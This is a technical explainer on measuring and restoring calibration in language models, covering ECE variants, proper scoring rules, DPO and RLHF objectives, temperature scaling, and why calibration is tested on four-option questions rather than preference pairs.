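# Measuring and restoring LLM calibration: four-option questions, two-way preference training, and where a calibration correction belongs

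## Calibration and preference training

A system that outputs probabilities is calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7 should be correct. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and choosing one, so we can ask whether those probabilities are calibrated.

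After a language model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, developers usually train it further on human or model judgements of which of two responses is better. This stage is called preference alignment. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that models are typically well calibrated before this stage and overconfident after it. They measured this on exam questions with four options and one right answer, although the training compares two responses, neither of which has to be right.

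### Measuring calibration

Calibration is a property of a long run of forecasts. A dry day after a forecast of an 80% chance of rain does not show that the forecaster is poorly calibrated. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song et al., 2021) reproduces a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920 that shows how to check calibration. The table groups the forecasts by stated probability and counts the wet days in each group. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of the time, so forecasts in that range were slightly too low.

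The confidence of a classifier, a model that picks one of several classes, usually means the probability it gives to its top choice. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) illustrates calibration with 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. A model rarely produces the same confidence twice, so researchers sort its predictions into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots these averages, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every bin lies on the diagonal. Bins below the diagonal are overconfident because their accuracy is lower than their confidence, and bins above it are underconfident. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) reverses these two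 labels when it describes the diagram. With four options, the top choice cannot have a probability below 0.25, so the diagram is empty to the left of that value.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. In the version that looks only at the top option, conf-ECE, the formula is

$$\text{conf-ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

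where $N$ is the number of predictions, $M$ the number of bins, $|B_m|$ the number of predictions in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and the average confidence in that bin. Suppose a model answers 200 questions. On 100 of them its confidence is 0.9 and it gets 70 right, a gap of 0.20. On the other 100 its confidence is 0.5 and it gets 50 right, a gap of zero. Each bin holds half of the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. Because the formula takes absolute values, a model that was right 70% of the time at confidence 0.5 would add just as much error as one that was right 50% of the time at confidence 0.7. The direction of the error is visible only in the diagram.

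Classwise ECE, or cw-ECE, takes in the probabilities of the losing options too. For each option $j$ out of $K$, it bins all the predictions by the probability they give to $j$ and compares that probability with how often $j$ was in fact the answer. It then averages over the options:

$$\text{cw-ECE}=\frac{E_1+E_2+\dots+E_K}{K},\qquad E_j=\sum_{m}\frac{n_{m,j}}{N}\,\bigl|\text{freq}_{m,j}-\text{conf}_{m,j}\bigr|.$$

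Here $E_j$ is the error for option $j$ alone, $n_{m,j}$ is the number of predictions in the $m$-th bin for that option, $\text{freq}_{m,j}$ is the share of questions in the bin whose answer is $j$, and $\text{conf}_{m,j}$ is the average probability given to $j$ in the bin. Silva Filho and colleagues compute both measures on the same 30 predictions over three classes. The class errors of 0.187, 0.147 and 0.202 average to a cw-ECE of 0.179, while the conf-ECE is 0.212. The two measures therefore can't be compared directly, and a low value of one does not guarantee a low value of the other. Xiao and colleagues state in an appendix that classwise calibration implies confidence calibration, but Silva Filho and colleagues give a contrived counterexample of 40 predictions with no classwise error, in which the 20 predictions with a top confidence of 0.4 are right only 35% of the time.

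The number of bins also affects the measured calibration error, sometimes a lot. Xiao and colleagues report that the aligned model Olmo2-7B has a conf-ECE of 0.133 on a science test with ten bins and 0.091 with fourteen. For that reason alone, differences of a few hundredths between two methods deserve some suspicion.

### Proper scoring rules

A more basic weakness of ECE is that a useless model can score perfectly on it. On a four-option exam whose right answers are spread evenly across A, B, C and D, a model that gives each letter 25% on every question has a confidence of 0.25, an accuracy of 25% and an ECE of zero. Silva Filho and colleagues therefore advise researchers to read ECE alongside a proper scoring rule, a loss that is lowest on average when the forecaster reports the true probability. The rule is strictly proper if only the true probability attains that minimum.

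The two standard examples are log loss and the Brier score. Write $s_j$ for the probability given to class $j$, and let $y_j$ be 1 for the class that turned out true and 0 for the others. Then

$$\text{log loss}=-\sum_{j=1}^{K}y_j\log s_j,\qquad \text{Brier score}=\sum_{j=1}^{K}(s_j-y_j)^2.$$

Log loss depends only on the probability given to the true class, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The Brier score never exceeds 2.

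Both the Brier score and log loss reward honest forecasts. If an event has a true chance of 0.7, a forecaster who reports 0.7 has an average Brier score of 0.42 and an average log loss of 0.61 (with natural logarithms). One who exaggerates to 0.9 does worse, with averages of 0.50 and 0.76. A penalty equal to one minus the probability given to the true outcome rewards exaggeration, though it looks just as reasonable. Under that rule, the honest report has an average penalty of 0.42, while a report of complete certainty that the event will happen averages only 0.30. The rule is therefore improper, and a forecaster who minimised the penalty would always claim to be certain.

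A proper score also separates calibration from the ability to tell cases apart. Its average splits into a calibration loss, the mismatch between stated and actual frequencies, and a refinement loss, which arises when cases with different answers receive the same forecast. In a ten-case example from Silva Filho and colleagues, a Brier score of 0.71 splits into 0.19 of calibration loss and 0.52 of refinement loss. Relabelling the probabilities could remove at most the 0.19. The model that always gives each letter 25% has no calibration loss, but its refinement loss is the largest a calibrated forecast can have on such an exam.

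Most neural networks are trained to minimise log loss, also called cross-entropy, but Guo and colleagues found that most modern ones are not well calibrated. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by raising its confidence, and that extra confidence is not matched by accuracy on new examples. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% over a stretch of training in which the network was overfitting the log loss. Properness concerns the average loss over the whole population of cases, so it does not ensure calibration in a network that has more or less memorised its training sample.

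### Reading confidence off a language model

Applying any of this to a language model requires a probability for each answer, which multiple-choice questions make easy to obtain. Xiao and colleagues give an example from MedMCQA, a collection of medical entrance-exam questions. It asks which substance has great difficulty inducing antibodies and offers (A) polysaccharide, (B) protein, (C) antigen and (D) effector. The right answer is A. The prompt ends with an instruction to answer with a single letter, so the model's next token should be that letter, and the experimenter reads off the probabilities of the four letters at that position.

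They will not quite add up to 1, since some probability goes to other tokens. Say the model gives 0.54 to A, 0.18 to B, 0.12 to C and 0.06 to D (these figures are made up), which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Dividing each by their sum, 0.90, gives option confidences of 0.60, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07. In symbols,

$$\hat p_j(x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(j\mid x)}{\sum_{j'\in\{A,B,C,D\}}\pi_\theta(j'\mid x)},$$

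where $x$ is the question with its options and $\pi_\theta(j\mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to letter $j$ as the next token. The largest of the four is the confidence that goes into conf-ECE. This is a different thing from asking the model to write "I am 60% sure", and the two need not agree.

### From comparisons to a training loss

Preference alignment starts from records of a different kind. An annotator sees a prompt $x$ with two responses and marks one as better; call the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. To turn such comparisons into something a model can learn from, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a hidden numerical quality, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and the chance that people prefer one response depends on the difference:

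$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma(r_1-r_2),\qquad r_1=r(x,y_1),\quad r_2=r(x,y_2).$$

The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a reward lead of 1 gives 0.73. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in stages. Developers first fine-tune the pre-trained model on good example responses. They then fit a separate reward model $r_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, to the comparisons, and finally train the language model to produce responses that the reward model rates highly:

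$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[r_\phi(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr].$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts $x$ from a dataset $\mathcal D$ and responses $y$ that the model generates. In the second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from before this stage, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference. Without this penalty, the model could drift into odd text that the reward model overrates, or settle on a single high-scoring answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes the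 InstructGPT models, applies the penalty at each token to guard against the first problem.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The objective above has a known best solution, from which one can write the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities, up to a term that cancels whenever two responses to the same prompt meet. Putting that into Bradley–Terry gives a pair probability, the probability implied by the model that the chosen response beats the rejected one:

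$$p_\theta(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\bigr),\qquad \Delta(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The quantity $\Delta(y)$ measures how much training has raised or lowered the log-probability of a response $y$ relative to the reference model. At the start of training the two models are identical, so $\Delta(y)$ is zero for every response and every pair probability is 0.5.

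Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises the average of its negative logarithm over the recorded comparisons:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[\log p_\theta(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)\bigr],$$

with $\mathcal D$ now standing for the set of comparisons.

Small values of $\beta$ permit very large moves away from the reference model before the loss levels off. If $\beta=0.1$ and training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the difference is 10, the preference score is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the pair probability is 0.73. To reach 0.9, the difference must grow to about 22, which shifts the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 3.5 billion. With $\beta=0.5$, a difference of 4.4 is enough to reach the same probability.

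Apart from the language model that supplies the score, the DPO loss is logistic regression with two classes, one for each response being preferred. Rafailov and colleagues call it a binary cross-entropy, which is another name for log loss. It is therefore strictly proper for the pair probability, meaning the probability that a given response is preferred to the other. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer that response, the average loss on the pair is lowest at a pair probability of 0.7. The loss does not include the letters A to D, and it depends on whether an answer is true only to the extent that annotators reward truth.

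### Correcting confidence afterwards

The simplest remedy for an overconfident classifier leaves its training alone. Temperature scaling divides all of the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities, by a single number $T$:

$$\hat q_j=\frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_{k}e^{z_k/T}},$$

where $z_j$ is the logit of option $j$ and $\hat q_j$ its corrected probability. A $T$ above 1 softens the distribution and a $T$ below 1 sharpens it. With $T=2$, the option confidences of 0.60, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07 in the made-up example become 0.42, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.14. The order never changes, so the model picks the same answer as before and its accuracy stays exactly where it was. Guo and colleagues choose $T$ by minimising log loss on held-out data. For one image network on CIFAR-100 this single number cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Xiao and colleagues, who use temperature scaling as a baseline,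 search instead for the $T$ that gives the lowest ECE, which is a slightly different target and not a proper score.

"Post-hoc" calibration has a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow sense, which Silva Filho and colleagues use, a post-hoc method fits a map from the model's outputs to better-calibrated ones and leaves the weights unchanged. Temperature scaling is the standard example. Wang makes the same distinction when he lists post-hoc methods separately from regularisation during training. In the wide sense, post-hoc calibration is any correction made after alignment, including further training that changes the weights. Xiao and colleagues use such training, partly because the public can often download only the final aligned model and not its predecessors. An argument that calibration "should be done post-hoc" may support either practice, and evidence for temperature scaling is not automatically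 evidence for retraining.

The alternative is to add a calibration regulariser to the preference loss during alignment. Such regularisers are meant to curb overconfidence. Label smoothing, for example, sets the target for the correct class a little below 1. These methods come from ordinary classification, where they soften the model's confidence in an answer. In DPO, they would soften the pair probability instead.

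Why do researchers train a model on pairs of responses and then measure its calibration on a different task, and what can they learn about the training from the result? Does it make sense to put a calibration regulariser in the preference loss when the confidence that needs correcting is the model's confidence in answer A, B, C or D?

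## Why calibration is measured on multiple-choice questions, not preference pairs

A calibration test needs a confidence for every prediction and a verdict on whether the prediction was right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that most benchmarks for language models already supply both. Multiple-choice exam questions do so most simply. Preference pairs can supply both too, but their confidence is about which response people will choose, which is not always the correct one.

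### The case for lettered options

A multiple-choice question has an answer key, so nobody has to judge the model's response. It also has a fixed list of options, which matters because a model answering freely can phrase the same answer in several ways. Asked who the first president of the United States was, it may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and neither number is its confidence that the answer is Washington. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) gives this as the reason for showing the model the options before it answers. When each option has a letter, the experimenter can read the model's confidence in that option from the probability of a single token.

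Researchers had scored models over lists of candidate answers before that. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) did so for the question-answering models of its day. It found that their probabilities matched their accuracy poorly, even where accuracy was high, and that temperature scaling improved the match.

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic got a more encouraging result. They tested four pretrained models, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on every multiple-choice task in BIG Bench, a large collaborative collection of tests, and on four other question sets, including MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects. They computed ECE on the model's top option, using ten bins with equal numbers of predictions rather than equal widths. The largest models were well calibrated in the lettered format. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases,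 and improved further when the prompt included five solved examples.

They then ran what they call a quick experiment on an RLHF-trained version of one of the same pretrained models. Its calibration looked very poor, but dividing its logits by 2.5 (a temperature of 2.5) largely repaired it on three different evaluations. For example, if a model gives one letter a probability of 0.94 and the other three 0.02 each, this temperature lowers the 0.94 to 0.61. Since the same temperature worked on all three evaluations, RLHF had probably sharpened the model's probabilities fairly uniformly and preserved much of the information about which answers were uncertain. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can undo.

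The best-known evidence came the next year, in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It contains two calibration plots for the same subset of MMLU, one for the pretrained GPT-4 and one for the model after post-training, which included RLHF. Both plots bin the probabilities of all four letters, including those of the options the model rejected. OpenAI describes the pretrained model as highly calibrated and says that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". On the multiple-choice questions in a separate set of exams, the two models did equally well on average. If that also holds for the MMLU subset, post-training made the model's confidence less accurate without reducing its ability to answer the questions. Because the plots compare the model before and after all of post-training, they cannot isolate the effect of preference comparisons.

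Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

The best argument for multiple choice is that it allows before-and-after comparisons like OpenAI's. A pretrained model can't reliably hold a conversation, but it can complete an exam question with a letter, so the same test works at every stage of training. The pair probability in DPO provides no such baseline because it is 0.5 for every pair until training starts. Outsiders often can't compute it after training, because the developer may not have released the reference model.

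Xiao and colleagues give a more modest reason for using multiple-choice questions, which they call a crucial scenario where calibration "can be conveniently evaluated". Convenience would be a stronger reason if multiple-choice and open-ended questions measured the same thing, but a model's confidence in a letter may differ from its confidence in a page of advice, which is what most users want. Kadavath and colleagues say that they care most about open-ended answers and treat the lettered questions as a starting point.

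Still, this convenient test can reveal large differences in calibration between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when its average confidence was 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar confidence. Both models faced the same format, so the format alone cannot account for the 38-point difference. The experimenters could make this comparison only on multiple-choice questions, because they had no accepted way to get a probability for a long answer.

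### Checking the pair probability itself

The argument for preference pairs is more direct. A preference loss trains a model to predict which of two responses people will choose, so held-out comparisons test the same probability that the model was trained to predict. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, recommends that developers judge reward models by their accuracy and calibration on held-out pairs, as well as by their downstream effects.

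Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic measured calibration on preference pairs in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model and at each turn picked the more helpful of two responses, or the more harmful one when the task was to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers fitted reward models, which they call preference models, to these choices. They then plotted how often the higher-scored response won at each score gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, for example, a response that scores 2 points higher should win 88% of the time. The models fitted only to helpfulness data followed the predicted curve very closely, while those fitted to both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

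The same training recipe produced both these reward models and the RLHF language model that Kadavath and colleagues tested. The reward models were well calibrated or slightly underconfident about preference pairs, but the language model was badly overconfident in its answer letters. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions therefore need not come from a reward model that is overconfident about people's preferences.

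However, reward models are less reliable on the high-scoring responses that reinforcement learning trains a language model to produce. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a language model against one of the two. The two reward models gave its responses similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other. So a reward model that is well calibrated on ordinary pairs may not be well calibrated on the responses of a heavily trained language model.

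Preference datasets usually store the winning response in a fixed position, so the recorded outcome is always the same, and a naive reliability diagram would show every forecast coming true. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which reports ECE and Brier scores for reward models, stores its data this way, and its diagrams cover only half of the probability range. One sound way to avoid the problem is to take the response that the model favours, whose probability is at least 0.5, and count how often people chose it.

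### One right response among four

Researchers test reward models for accuracy more often than for calibration. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used accuracy test with 1,865 prompts. In five of its six categories, the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones. Random guessing is right 25% of the time, compared with 50% on tests with two responses, which leaves more room between chance and the best models.

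Malik and colleagues used quality checks instead of human preferences because preferences are partly subjective. For the category on precise instructions, for example, short programs verify that a response obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u". As a result, their benchmark for preference models is much like a multiple-choice exam in which the options are whole responses.

The sixth category, Ties, contains 102 prompts with several equally good answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. Unlike plain accuracy, this measure takes the size of the scores into account, but it does not compare probabilities with frequencies.

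Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Calibrated Preference Learning*. To compute the ECE, they converted the four scores for each prompt into probabilities with the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry that divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all four exponentials. They left out Ties. Better-calibrated reward models tended to be more accurate, though the rankings by calibration and accuracy did not match exactly. The rankings agreed most for safety and for spotting off-topic responses, and least for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small mistake can ruin an answer in the last two categories, which would make confidence a worse guide to correctness there.

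They also prove that calibration on pairs and calibration on picking the best response do not imply each other. In an example adapted from one of their tables, a third of people rank three responses in the order 1, 2, 3, another third rank them 3, 2, 1, and the rest divide evenly among the other four orders. People then split evenly on every pair, so a reward model that gives all three responses the same score is perfectly calibrated on pairs. That model also predicts that each response will be the favourite of a third of people, but only a sixth put response 2 first.

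### What a preference label records

A pair in a preference dataset usually has a single label from a single annotator, while the correct probability for a response is the share of people who would prefer it. Calibration can still be measured from single labels, as it is for weather forecasts, but the measurement can't show whether the probability for each pair is correct. If a model gives its favoured response a probability of 0.7 on each of 100 pairs, and the annotators agree with it on 70, the ECE is zero. It could be that 70% of people would agree with the model on every pair, or that everyone would agree on 70 pairs and disagree on the other 30. Researchers need several labels for the same pair to distinguish these cases.

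In their account of overconfidence, Xiao and colleagues define preference collapse as a model's relative preference for a response exceeding the share of people who prefer it. Measuring this also requires knowing that share, which cannot be determined from one label. Some researchers do use the full spread of opinion. For example, Halpern and others (2025), cited by Thies and colleagues, train a group of reward models so that the group's combined prediction matches how annotators divided.

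The share also depends on who the annotators are. On about 320 comparisons, Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. The share doesn't measure how strongly people feel, either. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticises the Bradley–Terry loss for treating all pairs alike, however much the two responses differ in quality. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a related proof. The proof assumes that preferences depend on something the learner cannot observe, such as the annotator's circumstances, and that the training pairs are a uniform sample. The best-fitting scores then rank responses by their average chance of winning, not by how much good they do on average. A response that 60% of people mildly prefer and 40% detest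 would therefore rank higher than the alternative.

A larger difficulty is that a preferred response may be wrong. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that one public reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements expressing doubt an average of −1.86. Under Bradley–Terry, that gap implies a probability above 0.99 that people prefer the plain version. People in the study relied on plain statements 86% of the time and on hedged ones about 10% of the time. A reward model could therefore predict human choices quite well and still push a language model towards sounding confident.

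Bai and colleagues saw something similar in their own reward models. On a separate set of comparisons, three of the models' errors stood out for their high confidence. In each, the better response admitted ignorance and the worse one was polished but misleading. One polished response, about US presidential elections, gave the total number of electors as 270, when there are 538. Anthropic's researchers had written that text by hand, but the reward models had learned only from model-written text, so the example may overstate how often this happens in practice.

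For these reasons, a reward score cannot stand in for confidence in an answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) adds that a single score has no meaning as a probability, because only differences between scores affect the predictions. A developer who wants the probability that a response is correct has to fit a further calibration step to data about correctness.

Win rates don't measure calibration either. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, human labellers preferred GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts. That figure shows which model people liked better, but it doesn't take confidence into account. A reward model's accuracy on pairs also ignores confidence. If we multiply all its scores by ten, it picks the same winners, but a pair probability of 0.73 becomes 0.99995. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that when a language model is the judge, its poor calibration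 can also bias the win rates.

### Weak points of the multiple-choice test

Lettered questions also have problems, starting with the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues replaced option D in the MMLU questions with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply and calibration on D got much worse, because even the 52-billion-parameter model tended not to choose it. Adding twenty solved examples to the prompt did not help. The same model was well calibrated when they asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false, except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. So a model can give the listed options sensible relative probabilities and still fail to identify that none of them is right. The usual formula for option confidence hides this failure because it makes the four probabilities add up to 1 even if all four options are wrong.

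Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that measured confidence also depends on which tokens the experimenter counts as the answer. A comparison between two models is fair only if the experimenter uses the same prompt and the same method of reading off the letter for both.

The order of the options can by itself make a model overconfident. A model that knows nothing about a subject might be three times as likely to say A as any other letter, so its confidence in A is 0.5 on every question. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, it is right 25% of the time and its ECE is 0.25. If the experimenter instead asks each question four times, moving every option through every position, and averages the probabilities for each option, the confidence drops to 0.25 and the error disappears. The original error was real for anyone who used the model with one fixed order, but it came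 from the model's bias toward A rather than from the subject. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which asks language models to pick the best of the four responses in RewardBench 2, shuffles the responses first. Shuffling keeps such a bias from systematically favouring the right answer, but it does not remove the false confidence on any single question.

Calibration is harder to measure in models that reason at length before answering. By the time such a model writes its letter, it has usually stated its conclusion, and the letter only repeats it. Suppose it works through a question ten times and concludes B seven times and C three times. It could still give its final letter a probability of 0.99 every time. If the model is always nearly certain of its final letter, the ECE is roughly the error rate. The share of attempts that reach each answer, here 70% for B, is a more useful measure of confidence,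 but it takes many times the compute. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that an early mistake in the reasoning can carry through to the end, and that testing only the final answer will not show where the false confidence arose. They also cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own.

Xiao and colleagues avoid the problem by telling the model to give one letter and no explanation. Their results therefore describe a model's immediate answer, which may differ in accuracy and confidence from the answer it would reach after reasoning.

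Finally, a test can become too easy to be a good measure of calibration. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so a model that is right 96% of the time can be overconfident by at most 4 points on average. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 96.3% on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. At that accuracy, a test of 1,000 questions leaves only 37 wrong answers to show how the model behaves when it is wrong.

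A low ECE on such a test can be misleading. A model with 96% accuracy and a constant confidence of 0.99 has an ECE of 0.03, but it is wrong four times as often as its confidence implies. With 80% accuracy and a constant confidence of 0.85, the ECE rises to 0.05, although the model is wrong only a third more often than implied. Xiao and colleagues report calibration errors of 14 to 20 points in aligned models before any correction. Even 14 points of overconfidence could not occur on a test where the model scores above 86%.

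## What the number of classes changes

The number of classes changes the scale of the error measures, how much data a test needs and which cases one proof covers. But in a simple case that can be solved exactly, the mismatch between two responses in training and four options in testing does not explain why the model becomes overconfident.

### Chance floors and error scales

The probabilities of $K$ options add up to 1, so the highest is at least $1/K$, which is 0.5 with two options and 0.25 with four. A model can therefore reasonably have 0.4 confidence in its best answer to a four-option question, but it can't with only two options. If a model picks the right one of two answers only 40% of the time, softening its confidence cannot calibrate it, because its confidence can't fall below 0.5 unless it switches answers.

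The floor also determines how badly calibrated a guesser can be. Suppose a model picks an option at random and assigns it a probability of 1, on an exam where each option is correct equally often.

| Options | Lowest top confidence | conf-ECE | cw-ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The rise in conf-ECE reflects a real increase in error, because a guess among more options is wrong more often. The fall in cw-ECE comes only from averaging over more options. On any one question, the gaps between the forecast and the outcome add up to at most 2 across all $K$ options, so their average cannot exceed $2/K$.

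The same averaging affects milder overconfidence. If a model gives its top option 0.2 too much, it gives the others 0.2 too little in total. The gaps then add up to at most 0.4, which averages to 0.2 with two options and 0.1 with four. Xiao and colleagues report a conf-ECE of 0.195 and a cw-ECE of 0.095 for a version of Llama 3.1 aligned with DPO. The cw-ECE is about half the conf-ECE, as expected with four options, and does not mean the model is better calibrated on the losing options.

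Some papers also leave out the division by $K$. *Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) defines cw-ECE as an average over classes but lists a value of 0.424 for one network on CIFAR-100. With 100 classes, an average cannot exceed 0.02, so the paper's figures make sense only as totals.

### What the top confidence leaves out

With two options, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, but with four, a top confidence of 0.6 leaves 0.4 to divide among the other three. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) shows why the division can matter, using the example of two image classifiers for a self-driving car. Both give "no creature" a probability of 0.9, but one gives the remaining 0.1 to "person" and the other to "animal". Conf-ECE treats the two forecasts alike, though the car might need to respond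 to them differently.

By a stricter standard, a model is fully calibrated if, among all questions that receive the same list of probabilities, each option is correct as often as the list implies. Checking this requires far more data as the number of options grows. If we round probabilities to the nearest tenth, there are 11 possible lists for two options and 286 for four. Xiao and colleagues test on 2,000 questions, which would leave about seven per list on average.

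Full calibration implies both classwise and confidence calibration. With two options, full and classwise calibration are equivalent, but confidence calibration is weaker, although Vaicenavicius and colleagues state that all three are equivalent. Suppose a model answers "yes" with confidence 0.6 on half of its questions and is right on 20% of those, and answers "no" with confidence 0.6 on the other half and is always right. It is right 60% of the time overall, so it is confidence-calibrated, even though 0.6 is too high for its "yes" answers and too low for its "no" answers.

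The appendix to Xiao and colleagues' paper states that classwise calibration implies confidence calibration. This is true whenever the top confidence is above 1/2. Only one option can have a probability above 1/2, so an option with a probability of 0.7 is always the model's choice. Under classwise calibration, each letter is right on 70% of the questions where it has that probability, so pooling the letters gives an accuracy of 70% at confidence 0.7.

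The argument fails for probabilities of 1/2 or below, because an option with a probability of 0.4 may be the first choice on one question and the second choice on another. Classwise calibration constrains only the average of the two cases. In the following made-up exam, each letter appears in each place in the ranking equally often.

| Questions | Forecast, from first to last choice | Share of questions on which each choice is right |
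|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Second half | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |

An option with a probability of 0.4 is right 30% of the time in the first half and 50% in the second, which averages to 40%. The other probabilities match their frequencies too, so the cw-ECE is zero. But when the model's top confidence is 0.4, its top option is right only 30% of the time, and the conf-ECE is 0.05. The counterexample from Silva Filho and colleagues works the same way.

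*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for image analysis, makes the fairly common mistake of ranking the classwise error as always at least as large as the top-label error. Kull and colleagues, whose definitions Xiao and colleagues follow closely, call both kinds of calibration weaker than full calibration, but this does not rank the two against each other. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give a three-class example in which both kinds hold and full calibration fails. One of its forecasts is (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), where the true chances are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Every top confidence in the example is 0.6, so it cannot show what happens when the top confidence is below 1/2.

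With two options, $1/K$ equals 1/2, so the problem cannot arise. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) gives a formula for the share of all possible forecasts that assign some class more than 1/2. By this formula, the share is three quarters with three classes, half with four and about 2% with ten. However, overconfident models mostly have confidence above 1/2. The aligned Llama model was right on 62% of the questions. If its error of 0.195 is nearly all overconfidence, its average confidence was about 0.82, and at most 36% of its answers could have had confidence of 1/2 or less. Xiao and colleagues also measured both errors separately, so their results do not depend on the false implication.

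### Multiclass calibration as a set of binary tests

Gupta and Ramdas point out that the common measures test only yes-or-no claims. Conf-ECE tests the claim that the model's top answer is right. On a four-option exam, cw-ECE tests, for each option, the claim that it is the answer. Full calibration does not reduce to such claims, and they describe it as infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five classes.

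So conf-ECE on a four-option exam is already a binary test. It differs from a test of the pair probability in the event the model forecasts, which is a correct answer on the exam and a human preference in the pair test.

Pooling answers across classes can hide calibration errors. Gupta and Ramdas examined an image network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. When the network's confidence was between 0.5 and 0.6, its overall accuracy matched its confidence almost exactly, but it was right about 20% of the time when it chose one class and about 90% when it chose another. They therefore propose top-label calibration, which compares confidence with accuracy separately for each predicted class. On CIFAR-10, the resulting error was often two to three times the conf-ECE. Pooling can also hide errors across the answer letters on an exam. In Xiao and colleagues' plots for their retrained models, the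 results for individual letters stray from the diagonal, but the deviations cancel when they merge the letters into one plot.

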